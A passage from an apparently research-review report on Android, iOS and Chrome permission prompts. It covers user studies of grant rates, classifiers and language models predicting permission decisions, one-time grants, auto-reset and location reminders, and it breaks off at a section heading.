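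In practice, some people have little freedom to refuse a permission request. Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues interviewed 50 new internet users in and around Indian cities for *I Just Press Allow* (2026). A construction worker tried to book a ride with an app that requested her location, contacts and microphone. When she refused, the app would not open, although Google advises developers to keep an app working as well as it can after a refusal. She tried several times, gave in, and has since pressed "Allow" for every app. "I feel like I'm not really choosing," she said. The researchers call this resigned consent.

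Often, someone other than the phone's owner answered the prompt. A domestic worker handed her phone to her son whenever a request appeared, and did not know what he had pressed. A tailor who asked a shopkeeper to install a loan app saw requests for access to her camera and text messages, and he told her they were normal. In such cases, a record of grants does not show what the owner understood or wanted.

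The Indian study shows what can go wrong when designers assume that each person reads and answers their own prompts. It cannot show how widespread these problems are, because the researchers found participants through local contacts and deliberately looked for people who did not know what happens in the background on their phones.

Asking during a task can also mislead people. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, five of whom had Down syndrome, respond to security and privacy notices. In one task, the participants opened a weather app to find the temperature and saw requests to use their location, send notifications and track them across other companies' apps.

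Participants used the task to work out what the requests meant. One woman thought "tracking" referred to the weather, even after a researcher twice tried to redirect her. Three people interpreted the tracking request based on the location request they had just seen. When people were unsure what a button would do, they often hesitated, avoided it or asked for help. Participants used borrowed phones and knew the study was about security, and four had a support person with them, so they may have behaved differently at home. The tracking mistake is still instructive because runtime prompts depend on the task to explain the request. Checking a forecast is a good reason to share a location, but it can also make an unrelated request for advertising data look like part of the weather service.

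### Why a high grant rate proves so little

The 84% grant rate could mean that people tap "Allow" without thinking, or that most requests are reasonable.

Users can grant the same share of requests whether they decide well or badly. Suppose a woman answers 100 requests and, if she knew everything about the apps, would want to grant 84 of them. If she grants exactly those 84, all her answers match what she would want. If she instead grants the 16 she would want to refuse and refuses 16 she would want to grant, she still grants 84, but only 68 of her answers match. If she answered at random, granting 84% of requests, about 73 would match.

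A grant rate also leaves out decisions that people make outside the system's permission dialog. Someone who avoids intrusive apps will see fewer requests worth refusing. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, 15% of participants removed at least one app because of its permissions, and a removal does not count as a refused request. Some apps first show their own screen and open the system's dialog only if the person agrees. Cao and colleagues found 540 refusals on such screens. Including them would raise the study's denial rate from 16.7% to about 18%.

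A low grant rate doesn't prove that people are careful either. Bonné's participants refused 43% of location requests from travel and local apps, which often have an obvious use for location, but only 11% of those from communication apps. The 43% figure comes from fewer than 70 decisions. It is hard to say which answers were more sensible without knowing what the apps did with the data. Average denial rates by country ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, where the sample was small. Participants saw much the same Android dialogs everywhere, so the differences must come largely from who took part and which apps they used.

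Knowing more about a request can make people either more or less likely to grant it. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people granted more of the requests they expected. In Shen's experiment, people who understood exactly what a permission covered were less likely to grant it in some scenarios. When an invented ride-sharing app requested access to the calendar, 58% of Android users who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 66% of those who did not. These results are compatible because people who know why an app wants access have a reason to grant it, but may also have a reason to refuse if they know how much else the permission allows.

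Cao and colleagues also found that 296 of the 1,027 people with more than ten decisions were very concerned about privacy but refused fewer requests than average. They suggest that such people may choose their apps carefully and understand the requests better. In support, they report that people with high privacy scores expected 75% of the requests they received, compared with 69% for everyone else. But the high-scoring group also includes people who refused often, so the comparison does not show that the 296 were especially well informed.

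The reasons and expectations that people report show that not everyone taps "Allow" automatically, since surprise affects their answers. But people still granted 73% of the requests that surprised them. Some of these requests were probably legitimate. To find out how many, researchers would need to know what each app did with its access and what the person would have wanted if they had known.

### The missing comparison with install-time lists

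None of these studies randomly assigned people to either an install-time list or runtime prompts, so it is hard to say how much Android 6 improved decisions or which part of the change was responsible.

Comparing results from before and after 2015 is not enough to show whether runtime prompts led to better decisions. Bonné and colleagues compared their results with an earlier field study, in which 80% of participants would have liked to block at least one use of their data. Only 49% of their own participants refused a request, and they suggest that people may be growing more comfortable with granting permissions. But the earlier researchers had shown people what their apps had accessed over a week and asked what they would have blocked, while Bonné and colleagues recorded actual answers to a first request. People may object to more when they can see what an app has been doing and lose nothing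 by objecting. Bonné and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a more direct comparison.

After 2015, many people had both old apps that kept their install-time permissions and apps that used runtime prompts on the same phone. Any difference in how people treated the two kinds could come from the apps themselves rather than the permission system, because developers chose which system their apps used, and some may have kept the old one because it gave them more data.

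Android 6 also moved the question to the time of use, let people refuse one permission without losing the app, and replaced a detailed list with broad groups, all at the same time. An install-time list with a switch for each permission would have given people the same freedom to refuse. A useful experiment would therefore compare at least three groups using the same apps, one with the old list, one with a list with switches, and one with runtime prompts. Afterwards, the researchers could show participants what each app had accessed and ask which access they would have allowed. If people with switches did as well as people with runtime prompts, the benefit would come from being able to refuse, and timing would matter much less than Android's designers assumed.

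## Does a first answer hold for later uses of the same permission?

A user answers a runtime prompt with one moment in mind, but a standing grant applies that answer to every later use. If a woman lets a map app use her location to find her way across town, the app can also read it the next day, when she has forgotten that it is running. The grant fits her wishes only if she would give the same answer each time the app uses her location. Most people would do so most of the time, but apps use permissions so often that the exceptions add up to many unwanted accesses.

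### What people would have blocked

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, lent 36 people modified Android phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources and sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they would have prevented it.

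The 36 participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked about half of these because the app did not seem to need the access. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said. They would have blocked another third because they considered the data too private.

People would also have blocked a larger share of requests from apps running out of sight (43%) than from apps on the screen (29%). In the full log, only a quarter of requests came while the person had any sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. A runtime prompt usually appears when someone is using the app, so people tend to give their first answer in a situation that most requests don't share.

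These phones still used install-time lists, so participants had never given a first answer that the researchers could compare with later ones.

### Comparing first answers with later ones

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, made that comparison with 131 members of a university research panel over an average of 32 days each. About once a day, the phone prompted each person to say whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made, favouring the most frequent kinds of request. It could prompt them up to three times about the same app and permission in the same state of visibility. The researchers then counted how often each person's first answer about an app and a permission matched their later answers about the same pair.

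For the median participant, the first answer matched the later ones about 84% of the time. Allowing everything, as install-time consent does, matched the median participant's answers only 25% of the time. Across all participants, it would have matched 40% of answers, because they wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they were asked about.

The 84% figure covers two groups that differ widely. The researchers use the term "Defaulters" for the 53% of participants who refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", varied their answers more.

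| Rule | Contextuals | Defaulters | Everyone | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything (install-time list) | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Reuse the first answer for each app and permission | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% | 12.3 |
| Ask again if the app's visibility changes | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 15.8 |

The Defaulters' high score is weak evidence that a first answer is informative. Someone who refused 95% of requests at random would match their first answer about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The Contextuals are a better test, and their first answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

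Asking again when an app moved into or out of sight did not improve the match between people's answers and their preferences, and it added about three prompts per person. Visibility affects how often people refuse, but it does not reliably predict which requests a particular person would refuse.

The true figure is probably lower than 84%, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. They counted only requests that gave an app sensitive data, but Android's own prompt can appear when an app merely checks which location services the phone has. The user's answer then also covers the later request for the location itself.

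### How a 15% error rate adds up

In the 2015 study, apps obtained location data, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text message, 5,111 times a day on an average phone. If standing grants gave the wrong result 15% of the time, the daily number of errors would be:

5,111 × 0.15 ≈ 767

Some of these errors would deny access that the person wanted. In the 2017 study, unwanted accesses made up about 10% of all decisions under the first-answer rule, which lowers the estimate to about 510 a day. Wijesekera and colleagues write of "thousands of privacy violations" a day. Their logs contained a sensitive request about every six seconds, or 14,400 a day, and 15% of that is 2,160, but this calculation treats every error as a violation.

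Both estimates are rough because they assume that errors are spread evenly over frequent and rare requests. A single bad decision can also allow many unwanted accesses. An app that reads someone's location once a minute in the background makes 1,440 accesses a day under one grant. Revoking a few grants might therefore stop most of the unwanted accesses, if people knew which ones to revoke.

### Why people refuse 60% of requests in one study and grant 84% in another

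Bonné and colleagues found that people granted 84% of requests in real runtime prompts. (It is a coincidence that first answers also matched later ones 84% of the time.) This grant rate isn't directly comparable with the 60% refusal rate because the two studies measured different things.

Bonné and colleagues recorded answers to Android's own dialogs, which mostly appear when an app is on the screen and the person wants to use a feature. The 2017 study sampled from everything apps did, including in the background. More than half of its questions were about the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is but few people would think of as a feature. The prompt also made clear that the answer would not affect the app, so people lost nothing by refusing.

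People refuse fewer requests when refusing can have consequences for them. For *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues gave people phones that enforced their refusals for a week. The 37 participants with usable data refused 24% of requests. To keep apps from crashing, the phones often supplied harmless substitute data, such as a recording of whale song in place of microphone audio. The drop from 60% to 24% may not be entirely due to the consequences, because the two studies covered different people and permissions.

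First answers predicted later ones no better when refusals were real. They matched later answers 80% of the time for the median participant, and two thirds of the errors were unwanted accesses. Eleven participants did not know that an answer to an ordinary Android prompt carries over to later uses. Some thought it covered only the current session or a single use.

### Expectations and background use

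Mendes, Brandão and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, asked people about far more requests. They lent phones to 93 people in Portugal for at least a week each. Whenever an ordinary app requested a permission, the phone prompted the participant, unless it could reuse an answer from the previous 30 minutes. For each of 65,261 decisions, participants also said whether they had expected the request, given what they were doing.

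They had not expected 46% of the requests, and they allowed only 38% of those, compared with 92% of the requests they had expected. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that people granted 73% of the requests that surprised them in Android's own prompts. The difference may be that an unexpected prompt in an open app could belong to a feature the person is about to use, while a request from an app they are not using can't be explained that way.

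Under Android 9's default rules, the phone would have allowed 15% of all these requests even though the participant refused them, because the participant had already granted the app that permission. This is worse than the 2017 result, though Mendes and colleagues describe the two as identical. The 15% error rate in 2017 included wrongful refusals, and unwanted accesses alone came to about 10%. The Portuguese participants were mostly students, and more than half worked or studied in computing, so they may have been choosier about permissions than most people.

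The two studies also differ on the effect of visibility. Mendes and colleagues found that people allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% from background apps, a much smaller gap than in 2015. Visibility had more effect on expectations, since people expected about 60% of requests from visible apps and 34% from background apps. A while-in-use grant would therefore stop some unwanted accesses, but it would also block many background uses that people accept and still allow the third of visible requests that they refused.

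People fail to anticipate background use when they answer a prompt, possibly because apps use some resources both interactively and in the background. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (2017), Micinski, Votipka and colleagues examined 150 popular apps. They counted a use as interactive if it followed a related action, such as a tap on a "contacts" button, or was the main purpose of the screen. Apps used the camera, microphone and calendar almost exclusively interactively, but used location and contacts in both ways.

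The researchers then showed 961 people slideshows of an invented app. People were much more likely to expect access after a related action than in the background, and seeing one interactive use did not make them expect a background use later. A request at launch made them more likely to expect both, perhaps because it suggested the app might use the resource at any time. So a first answer is probably safer to reuse for the camera than for location. When someone grants location after tapping a "find nearby" button, there is little reason to think they are also agreeing to background access. Micinski and colleagues recommend asking about background access separately.

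### Predicting the next answer

Apps on the phones in Portugal made about 837 requests a day, so a phone cannot prompt its owner every time. It could instead predict the owner's answer and prompt only when the prediction is uncertain.

In the 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests into "allow" and "deny", on their participants' answers. They tried three kinds of information, or features:

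- the circumstances of the request, including the permission, the time of day and whether the app was visible;
- the person's habits, such as how they locked the phone, how long they spent on calls and how many of the websites they visited were encrypted;
- how often people had refused earlier requests in similar circumstances, including which other app was on the screen.

For each request, the classifier gives a decision and a probability. If the probability is above 0.6, the phone acts on the decision, and otherwise it asks the user. A new user starts with a model based on other people's answers. The phone then asks about each new combination of app, permission and visibility the first time it comes up, until it has about twelve answers. In the study, this was about as many prompts as Android's ordinary system would have shown.

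Past refusals were by far the most useful information. The classifier was right 83.7% of the time when it used the circumstances and the person's identity, and 83.9% when it used habits instead of identity. Replacing habits with past refusals raised this to 92.2%. The name of the requesting app did not help.

The paper gives several figures for the accuracy of the whole approach. For the 92.2%, the researchers split all the answers at random into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. The classifier could therefore learn from a person's later answers when predicting earlier ones, which a real phone could not do. The 96.8% in the abstract comes from a more realistic test, in which the classifier learned from other people's answers and a new user's first twelve, then predicted that user's later answers. The introduction gives 95%, which matches no result in the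 paper.

The Defaulters, whose answers are easy to predict, pull up the median of 96.8%. For the Contextuals, whose answers depend most on the situation, the classifier made 43% fewer errors than the first-answer rule. That would reduce their error rate from about 36% to about 20%.

Asking someone more questions does not always make their answers easier to predict. For ten of the 131 participants, the classifier still could not predict some answers with confidence after twelve prompts, and its median accuracy for these ten was about 60%. They may have answered at random or relied on something the phone did not record. The researchers suggest asking such people less often and accepting more errors.

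In the 2018 field test, a classifier made real decisions on people's phones. It was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 80% for the first-answer rule. The 95% in that paper's introduction comes from a version the researchers ran on the data afterwards. Only four participants saw an extra prompt because the classifier was unsure, and each saw one.

High accuracy is easier to reach when people allow most requests, as they did here, so the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1, is more informative. For refusals, it combines the share of a person's refusals that the system predicted with the share of its predicted refusals that were right. This score rose only from 0.45 under the first-answer rule to 0.50 with the classifier on the phone, while the score for grants rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The main reason to have a classifier is to catch access that people do not want, but this one was much better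 at recognising access they did want.

### Decisions by language models

A language model can work from a description of someone's preferences, without a history of their answers. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had 307 people in the United States and Britain write short statements about their attitude to sharing data. They then made 14,682 decisions about requests from 14 well-known apps. Some requests named only the app and the resource, while others came with a scenario, such as pressing a button to phone a driver.

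Without the statements, six models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the tasks. Individual decisions were harder to match. GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of them without the statements and 70.4% with the statements. Including the statement raised agreement by as much as 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. Some of the people whose statements did not help had described themselves as relaxed about privacy but then refused often, or the reverse. Adding a few of each person's decisions did not improve agreement, but it made the model more cautious.

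The model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the person. The researchers showed participants some of its decisions along with its reasons. In 611 cases where the two had disagreed about whether to allow access, participants accepted the model's decision 49% of the time. Of these cases, they accepted 60% of the model's refusals but only 27% of its approvals. This is weak evidence that the model was right, because participants had just read an argument for its decision and none for their own. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was correct or just persuasive.

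They also tested confidence thresholds, with a much stricter one for allowing access than for refusing it. At one setting, GPT-4o decided 64% of requests by itself and never allowed anything the person had refused. The researchers present this as a way to reduce the burden on users without security errors. But in 30% of those decisions, it refused access the person had allowed. On a real phone, that could break so many features that people would turn the system off.

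The decisions in this study were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in their descriptions. The newest of the six models, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. Later models may know more about apps, but they will still have trouble with people whose statements contradict their choices.

### Should a phone copy past choices?

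Even a perfect prediction of someone's next answer may not match what that person wants. Wu, Logas and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling End-User Affective Discomfort With Mobile App Permissions Across Physical Contexts*, argue that people often grant access that makes them uneasy, because they need the app or have come to see intrusive apps as normal. A system that learns from those choices will repeat them automatically and make the unease seem even more normal.

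A construction worker in India told Popuri and colleagues that she had given up refusing and now presses "Allow" for every app. A classifier could predict her answers with high confidence, so it would grant every request without prompting her again.

Wu and colleagues' own data support a narrower point, that concern depends on the situation. Twice a day for four weeks, 44 Americans imagined that an app on their phone was using a certain permission at that moment and rated their concern from 1 to 5. Concern was about half a point higher in a store than at home, but a quarter of a point lower when people were running errands than when they were working. Since people often run errands in stores, these effects partly cancel out. The type of permission mattered more. For example, concern was 1.2 points higher for recording audio than for using the phone's network connections.

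The researchers propose that automated systems should aim to reduce discomfort as well as predict decisions. They accept that concern is only part of what people want, since someone may be unconcerned about a request and still prefer to refuse it. People may also allow a request that concerns them. In the 2018 field test, participants could change the classifier's decisions in a settings screen, and most of those who gave apps more access said they did so to make a feature work. A phone that refused every request that made them uneasy would have disabled some of those features again.

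## What do one-time grants and automatic expiry change?

Letting a permission grant lapse limits the harm when a phone wrongly predicts what its owner will want later. A one-time grant lapses within minutes or hours, whereas automatic expiry removes a standing grant after weeks or months without use. Both help with grants that people have forgotten, but neither recovers data an app has already collected.

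### "Once" means one session

The rules below come from Apple's *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()*, a reference page for iPhone developers, from Android Developers and from Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*.

| | "Allow Once" on iOS | "Only this time" on Android | "Allow this time" in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Location | Location, camera, microphone | Location, camera, microphone |
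| What ends the grant | The app is no longer in use | The app spends a short time in the background, or the user revokes the grant | The user leaves or closes the page, the page spends 5 minutes in the background, 16 hours pass, or the user or an administrator revokes the grant |
| Access in the background | For a few seconds, or for as long as the app keeps tracking location under a blue indicator | For a short time, or until a task with a permanent notification ends, if the app started it while on screen | Location pauses at once; camera and microphone can continue, with a mark on the tab |
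| Next request | The same dialog, when the app next asks | The same dialog, when a feature next needs the resource | The same prompt, on the next visit |

Chrome introduced its one-time permission option on desktop computers in 2023 and later added it to Android phones, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome on Android gets one-tap unsubscribe from site notifications, more security features*.

Each of these one-time grants allows more than one location reading. Suppose a woman is using a map to find the nearest tram, and the map updates her position every ten seconds. She could use an iPhone app, an Android app or a website in Chrome on a laptop, and she picks the one-time option whenever she sees it.

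| Time | What she does | On either phone | In Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Taps "near me" and allows access once | Access starts | Access starts |
| 10:01 | Watches the map | New readings, no new dialog | New readings, no new prompt |
| 10:03 | Switches to her messages | Access soon ends and the grant lapses | Access pauses, but the grant remains |
| 10:06 | Returns to the map | A second dialog | Access resumes without a prompt |
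| 10:10 | Switches away again | The new grant soon lapses | Access pauses and a five-minute timer starts |
| 10:15 | Is still reading messages | No access | The grant lapses |
| 10:20 | Returns and taps "near me" | A third dialog | A second prompt |

In Chrome, her first one-time grant covered seven minutes of map use and about 42 readings. On the phones, it covered three minutes and about 18 readings, plus any taken just after she left the map.

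The phones' limits are less exact than Chrome's. Apple's 2024 talk *What's new in location authorization* describes a user who picks "Allow Once" and then briefly leaves the app to chat with a friend. The app has to request permission again when the user returns. It may need to make two requests if it also needs a precise location and the user normally shares only an approximate one. Developers can now leave the timing to iOS, which repeats the request when the app is back on screen.

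Google does not define Android's "short period". In a test of a preview version, an app lost its grant after less than a minute in the background (CommonsWare, *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More*, 2020). *Permission Permutations*, a chapter from one of CommonsWare's books for Android developers, reports that a user who closed an app and reopened it straight away saw no new dialog, but one who waited a while did.

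A session can also last for hours. On an iPhone, "Allow Once" can cover a whole run if the app keeps tracking location in the background, which at one reading per second means 2,400 readings in 40 minutes. Android allows the same if the app shows a permanent notification. In Chrome, a video call can keep camera access in a background tab until the 16-hour limit, the only fixed maximum in the three sets of rules.

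While a one-time grant lasts, an app or website can't tell it from a standing one. Apple reports it to the app as ordinary while-in-use access, and Chrome reports both kinds to the website as "granted". A site therefore can't give worse service to people who choose the temporary option, at least until the grant expires and the status changes.

### While-in-use grants

A while-in-use grant stops access between sessions without making the user answer again. According to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of Android's internal documentation from about 2020, when an app with this kind of location grant leaves the screen, Android keeps the permission but switches a related setting from "allowed" to "ignored". The location service then stops sending positions. Older apps don't crash, because the result is the same as on a phone that can't find any satellites.

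People seem to like the "while in use" option. Charmaine D'Silva, a product manager for privacy at Google, told Android Central in 2020 that most users chose it "more than 50% of the time". Her team had worried that people wouldn't understand the phrase. She did not give the number of prompts or say whether the figure included refusals. But her figure is consistent with the two-thirds share of location grants that Cao and colleagues found on Android 10. Neither figure measures whether people understood that the grant would still apply the next time they opened the app.

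Apple has also narrowed the "always" grant. It announced in the 2024 talk that the grant would take effect only while the app holds a location session that it started when it was on the screen.

According to the copy of Android's documentation, while-in-use limits applied to location, the camera and the microphone, but most other runtime permissions worked the same whether or not the app was visible. An app with access to contacts could therefore read the address book a year after anyone last opened the app.

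### Auto-reset on Android

Auto-reset addresses that gap. D'Silva described someone who installs a ride-sharing app while visiting a new city and never deletes it. The app needs its permissions only during the trip.

Google's *App hibernation* gives the limit only as "a few months" without use. When The Register (2021), a technology news site, asked for a more precise figure, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was being vague so that nobody could game the system. The vagueness probably achieves little, since the same article gives a command developers can use to read the limit from their own phones. A year earlier, Android Central had reported a limit of 39 days, just over one month.

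Opening the app, tapping its widget or responding to its notifications counts as use, but dismissing a notification does not. Use by another app also counts, which protects keyboards and password managers that people rarely open directly. In principle, two apps from the same developer could exploit this rule to keep each other's permissions from expiring.

A reset has the same effect as choosing "Deny" in the settings. Since Android 12, the system has also hibernated unused apps, which stops their background work and push notifications and clears their temporary files. The user gets a notification about the affected apps and can go from there to the settings to open or delete them, according to the Android Open Source Project. Opening an app ends its hibernation but doesn't restore its permissions, so the app has to ask for them again.

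Android exempts some apps, including those on a work profile, those a mobile carrier needs and those without an icon on the home screen or app list. The last exemption is awkward because an app without an icon is particularly easy to forget. Users can also exempt an app, and developers may ask them to. This makes sense for an app that reports a child's location to the family, since it is useful even if nobody opens it.

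Auto-reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. Google (2021) announced that it would extend the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10, but users still have to turn it on for apps built for those versions. An app that its developer abandoned in 2019 therefore keeps its permissions unless the user turns auto-reset on, even though abandoned apps are among those people are most likely to have stopped using.

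D'Silva said that Google preferred to remove access and tell people afterwards, because restoring a permission is easier than answering another question. Google's reminders about background location in Android 10 had instead asked people whether they wanted to keep the grant. D'Silva's reasoning is convincing for apps that people don't open, since most of them will never notice the lost access. It is less convincing for an app that works in the background, because the person may not notice the missing permission until they need it.

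### Unused site permissions in Chrome

A website can't use the camera after its page closes, so a forgotten grant does less harm in a browser. It is still risky because the site will already have access on the next visit, even if the site has a new owner or the user has forgotten it.

In December 2023, Google announced in *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome* that Chrome would remove unused site permissions. The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, sets the limit at 60 days without a visit. Chrome then resets the permission to its default, so the site has to ask again. Chrome later began removing notification permissions too, under separate rules.

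Chrome shows users which permissions it has removed in its Safety Check. A test version displayed a message that the user hadn't visited a site recently and that Chrome had removed the site's clipboard access, according to Windows Report's *Chrome Is Now Watching Your Clipboard Permissions*. Users can restore the permissions with one click, and the code appears to keep that option open for about a month. Android Authority found a switch for automatic removal in a 2024 test version of Chrome for Android.

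Restoring a site's permissions in this way also exempts the site from future automatic removal, so a single click can turn a grant that would have expired into one that lasts until the user revokes it. On Android, by contrast, the user normally returns to the app and answers a new dialog when a feature needs the access, which is a better time to judge whether to grant it.

Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* describes a much longer default limit of 13 months, which applies only in Firefox test builds. Firefox restarts the 13 months when the person clicks or types on a page, whereas Chrome restarts its 60 days after any visit. The difference in length suggests that browser makers have not agreed on when a grant counts as forgotten.

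### Who revokes grants by hand?

Automatic expiry would matter less if people regularly revoked old permissions themselves. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do with 132 Android users, mostly Europeans, whose average age was 26. For two weeks in April and May 2022, an app on their phones checked every two hours for permission changes and asked them for the reasons.

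The app recorded 2,866 changes, of which 1,802 were revocations, or almost 14 per person in two weeks. That seems to contradict Android's own documentation, which says in the copy hosted by AICP that "In reality few users do that" about revisiting past choices in the settings. The participants' answers were closer to the documentation than to the count. Of the 108 who had used Android's permission manager, 84 said they used it less than once a month.

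The count almost certainly overstates how often people acted. Because Android groups permissions, one tap on "location" can change approximate, precise and background access at once, which would have counted as three revocations. This also weakens the finding that people revoke permissions in bulk, which rests on an average of about four changes per app at a time. In most scans that showed changes, only one app was affected.

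Some revocations may not have been the users' decisions. The total includes 71 revocations of the permission to see which other apps are on the phone. Android grants this permission at installation and gives users no ordinary switch to revoke it, so app updates are a more likely cause. Prange and colleagues checked for auto-reset and found that it could explain few cases, because only 32 of the 808 revocations on phones with Android 11 or 12 affected apps that had gone unused during the study.

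People gave reasons for 682 of the revocations, and could choose more than one:

| Reason | Share of these revocations |
|---|---|
| Did not need the feature | 52% |
| Concerned about privacy | 31% |
| Did not think about it | 20% |
| Concerned about the security of the device | 13% |

Prange and colleagues conclude that people mostly revoked permissions when they rarely used the app or when its main function didn't need the permission. For example, some revoked camera or location access from TikTok and Instagram, where they could still watch other people's posts.

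People also had a poor idea of which permissions their apps held. Each day, participants answered questions in the study app about whether certain apps currently had certain permissions. When an app had the permission, they answered correctly 49% of the time, wrongly said no 21% of the time and didn't know 30% of the time. When it didn't, they answered "yes" 31% of the time. The average phone had about 99 apps and 280 granted permissions, so it's not surprising that people lost track.

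A platform that leaves revocation to its users therefore relies on them to remove access they often don't know about. Even if all the recorded revocations were deliberate, they would equal only about 5% of the 36,904 permissions that apps held when the study began. The participants had also volunteered for a study about permissions and answered questions about them for two weeks, so most phone owners probably revoke less.

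In half of the revocations, people said they didn't need the feature involved, which supports automatic expiry. But Android and Chrome track use of the whole app or site, not of each permission. Someone who recorded one TikTok video in 2022 and has opened the app every day since, only to watch videos, will never trigger auto-reset. Expiring each permission after a period without use would cover this case. For now, she is protected automatically only if she chose a one-time grant when she made the video.

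### More prompts in exchange for fewer forgotten grants

The number of prompts that one-time grants add depends on how often someone uses the app. A person who opens a map twice a day and always picks the one-time option could see 730 location dialogs a year. A ferry app opened three times a year would show them three. One-time grants therefore best suit rarely used apps, which are also the ones whose standing grants people are most likely to forget. Auto-reset adds far fewer prompts, because it leads to a new one only when someone returns to an app after a long absence.

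Frequent prompts may bring back the habituation that made people ignore install-time lists. Each prompt also gives the user another opportunity to choose a standing grant out of impatience or by mistake, and even a small chance of doing so adds up. For example, if someone who prefers one-time access has a hypothetical 5% chance of tapping the standing option at each prompt, the chance that they do so at least once in 20 prompts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

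Browsers could reduce this risk by making the temporary answer the default. In Firefox 115, access to location, the camera and the microphone was one-time unless the user ticked a box to make it last. Safari 16 on desktop computers treated location similarly, but its box extended access for only 24 hours. With a temporary default, people who answer without thinking would grant less access, although they would see more prompts.

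It is also unclear whether the one-time option reduces the access people grant overall. Suppose 20 out of 100 people choose it. If all 20 would otherwise have given a standing grant, apps get less access than before, but if all 20 would have refused, apps get more. Apple and Google both expect some people to use the option as a trial. Apple (2019) described "Allow Once" as a way to sample a feature, and Google told web developers that its option might make people more willing to try a feature but less willing to grant permanent access. A trial may well be in the user's interest, but it doesn't necessarily reduce data collection.

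There is very little public evidence on how often people choose one-time grants or whether they are better off for it. D'Silva told Android Central that people were using the option "pretty frequently" in the test versions of Android 11, but she gave no figure, and people who install test versions are not typical users. Google also cites user research showing that people often aren't ready to make a lasting decision about a website, but it gives no numbers either. Cao and colleagues recorded a wish for temporary grants, which is better evidence of demand, but their participants had not yet experienced the repeated prompts.

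Google probably knows much more about one-time grants, because Zholnin changed Android's code to log them as a separate kind of answer (*Add logging of one time permissions to PermissionGrantRequestResultReported atom*). To find out whether the one-time option helps, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same requests with or without it. They would then need to follow both groups for several months and compare how much data apps collected, how often people switched to standing grants and whether they still wanted the access they had given.

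## Do periodic reminders make people reconsider a standing grant?

Reminders can lead people to review their permissions, and some then reduce access, but the best evidence covers only eight days of reminders. A reminder here is a later notice that an app is using a standing grant, with an option to narrow or end the grant. Auto-reset does not affect an app that someone opens every week, even if the app also reads their location all night.

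People lose track of such grants. Boutet and Morel (2025), in *I'm Not for Sale*, asked 99 engineering students aged 20 to 26 to guess how many apps could access their location, and checked the guesses against the phones' settings. The guess was too low for 52 students, right for 38 and too high for seven. Almost three quarters had location access turned on for at least one app they didn't use every week. When asked why, 23 said they had forgotten to remove the access or never thought about it, but 15 had kept it deliberately in case they needed it. Fourteen students suggested a system-wide reminder of which apps have access, though this would mostly be a nuisance to the 15 who had kept it on purpose.

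### A map on the iPhone and a single notice on Android

iOS 8 already asked people occasionally whether an app should keep reading their location in the background, according to *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015). In iOS 13, released in 2019, Apple added a map of the places where the app had recorded the phone's location. The reminder also includes the developer's reason for wanting background access, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 13 now shows a map of where apps have been tracking*. Tesla's text, for example, mentioned using the phone as a car key. The user can keep "always" access or change it to a while-in-use grant.

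These reminders can recur, whereas iOS 13 shows only one follow-up question about extending a while-in-use grant to "always", an option the first dialog no longer offers. An Apple engineer explained in 2019 that, until the user answers, iOS reports "always" access to the app but shows a while-in-use grant in the user's settings.

Apple does not publish a schedule for the reminders. In 2026, a developer wrote on Apple's forum that people who travelled abroad saw the reminder soon afterwards. An Apple engineer replied, in *Advice on Keep Location Always permissions*, that nobody can predict when it will appear, but that location use affects the timing. Travel produces more location updates, which tends to make the reminder appear sooner. One advantage is that people are reminded about an app when it has been active. But a traveller's app may be active for a good reason, and someone changing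 trains in a foreign city may not have time to reconsider the permission.

Android 10's reminder is much less persistent. Android's *Background location access reminder* explains that the system sends a notification after an app reads the phone's precise location in the background. People see at most one of these a day, so if three apps trigger a reminder on Monday, the notifications take 72 hours to appear. An app with "all the time" access triggers a reminder only the first time it reads the location in the background. Most preinstalled apps and apps that use only approximate location don't trigger one.

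The Android rules prevent nagging, but they don't provide for a second notice if an app starts using a permission more often. For example, a shopping app might read a phone's location once in its first week, and the owner might decide that this is harmless. A year later, the app could start reading the location every minute without the owner being notified again.

Both systems also cover only background access. The students in Boutet and Morel's survey had, on average, granted "always" location access to about three apps and while-in-use access to 11, so most of their location grants would never have led to a reminder.

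### A field study of daily reminders

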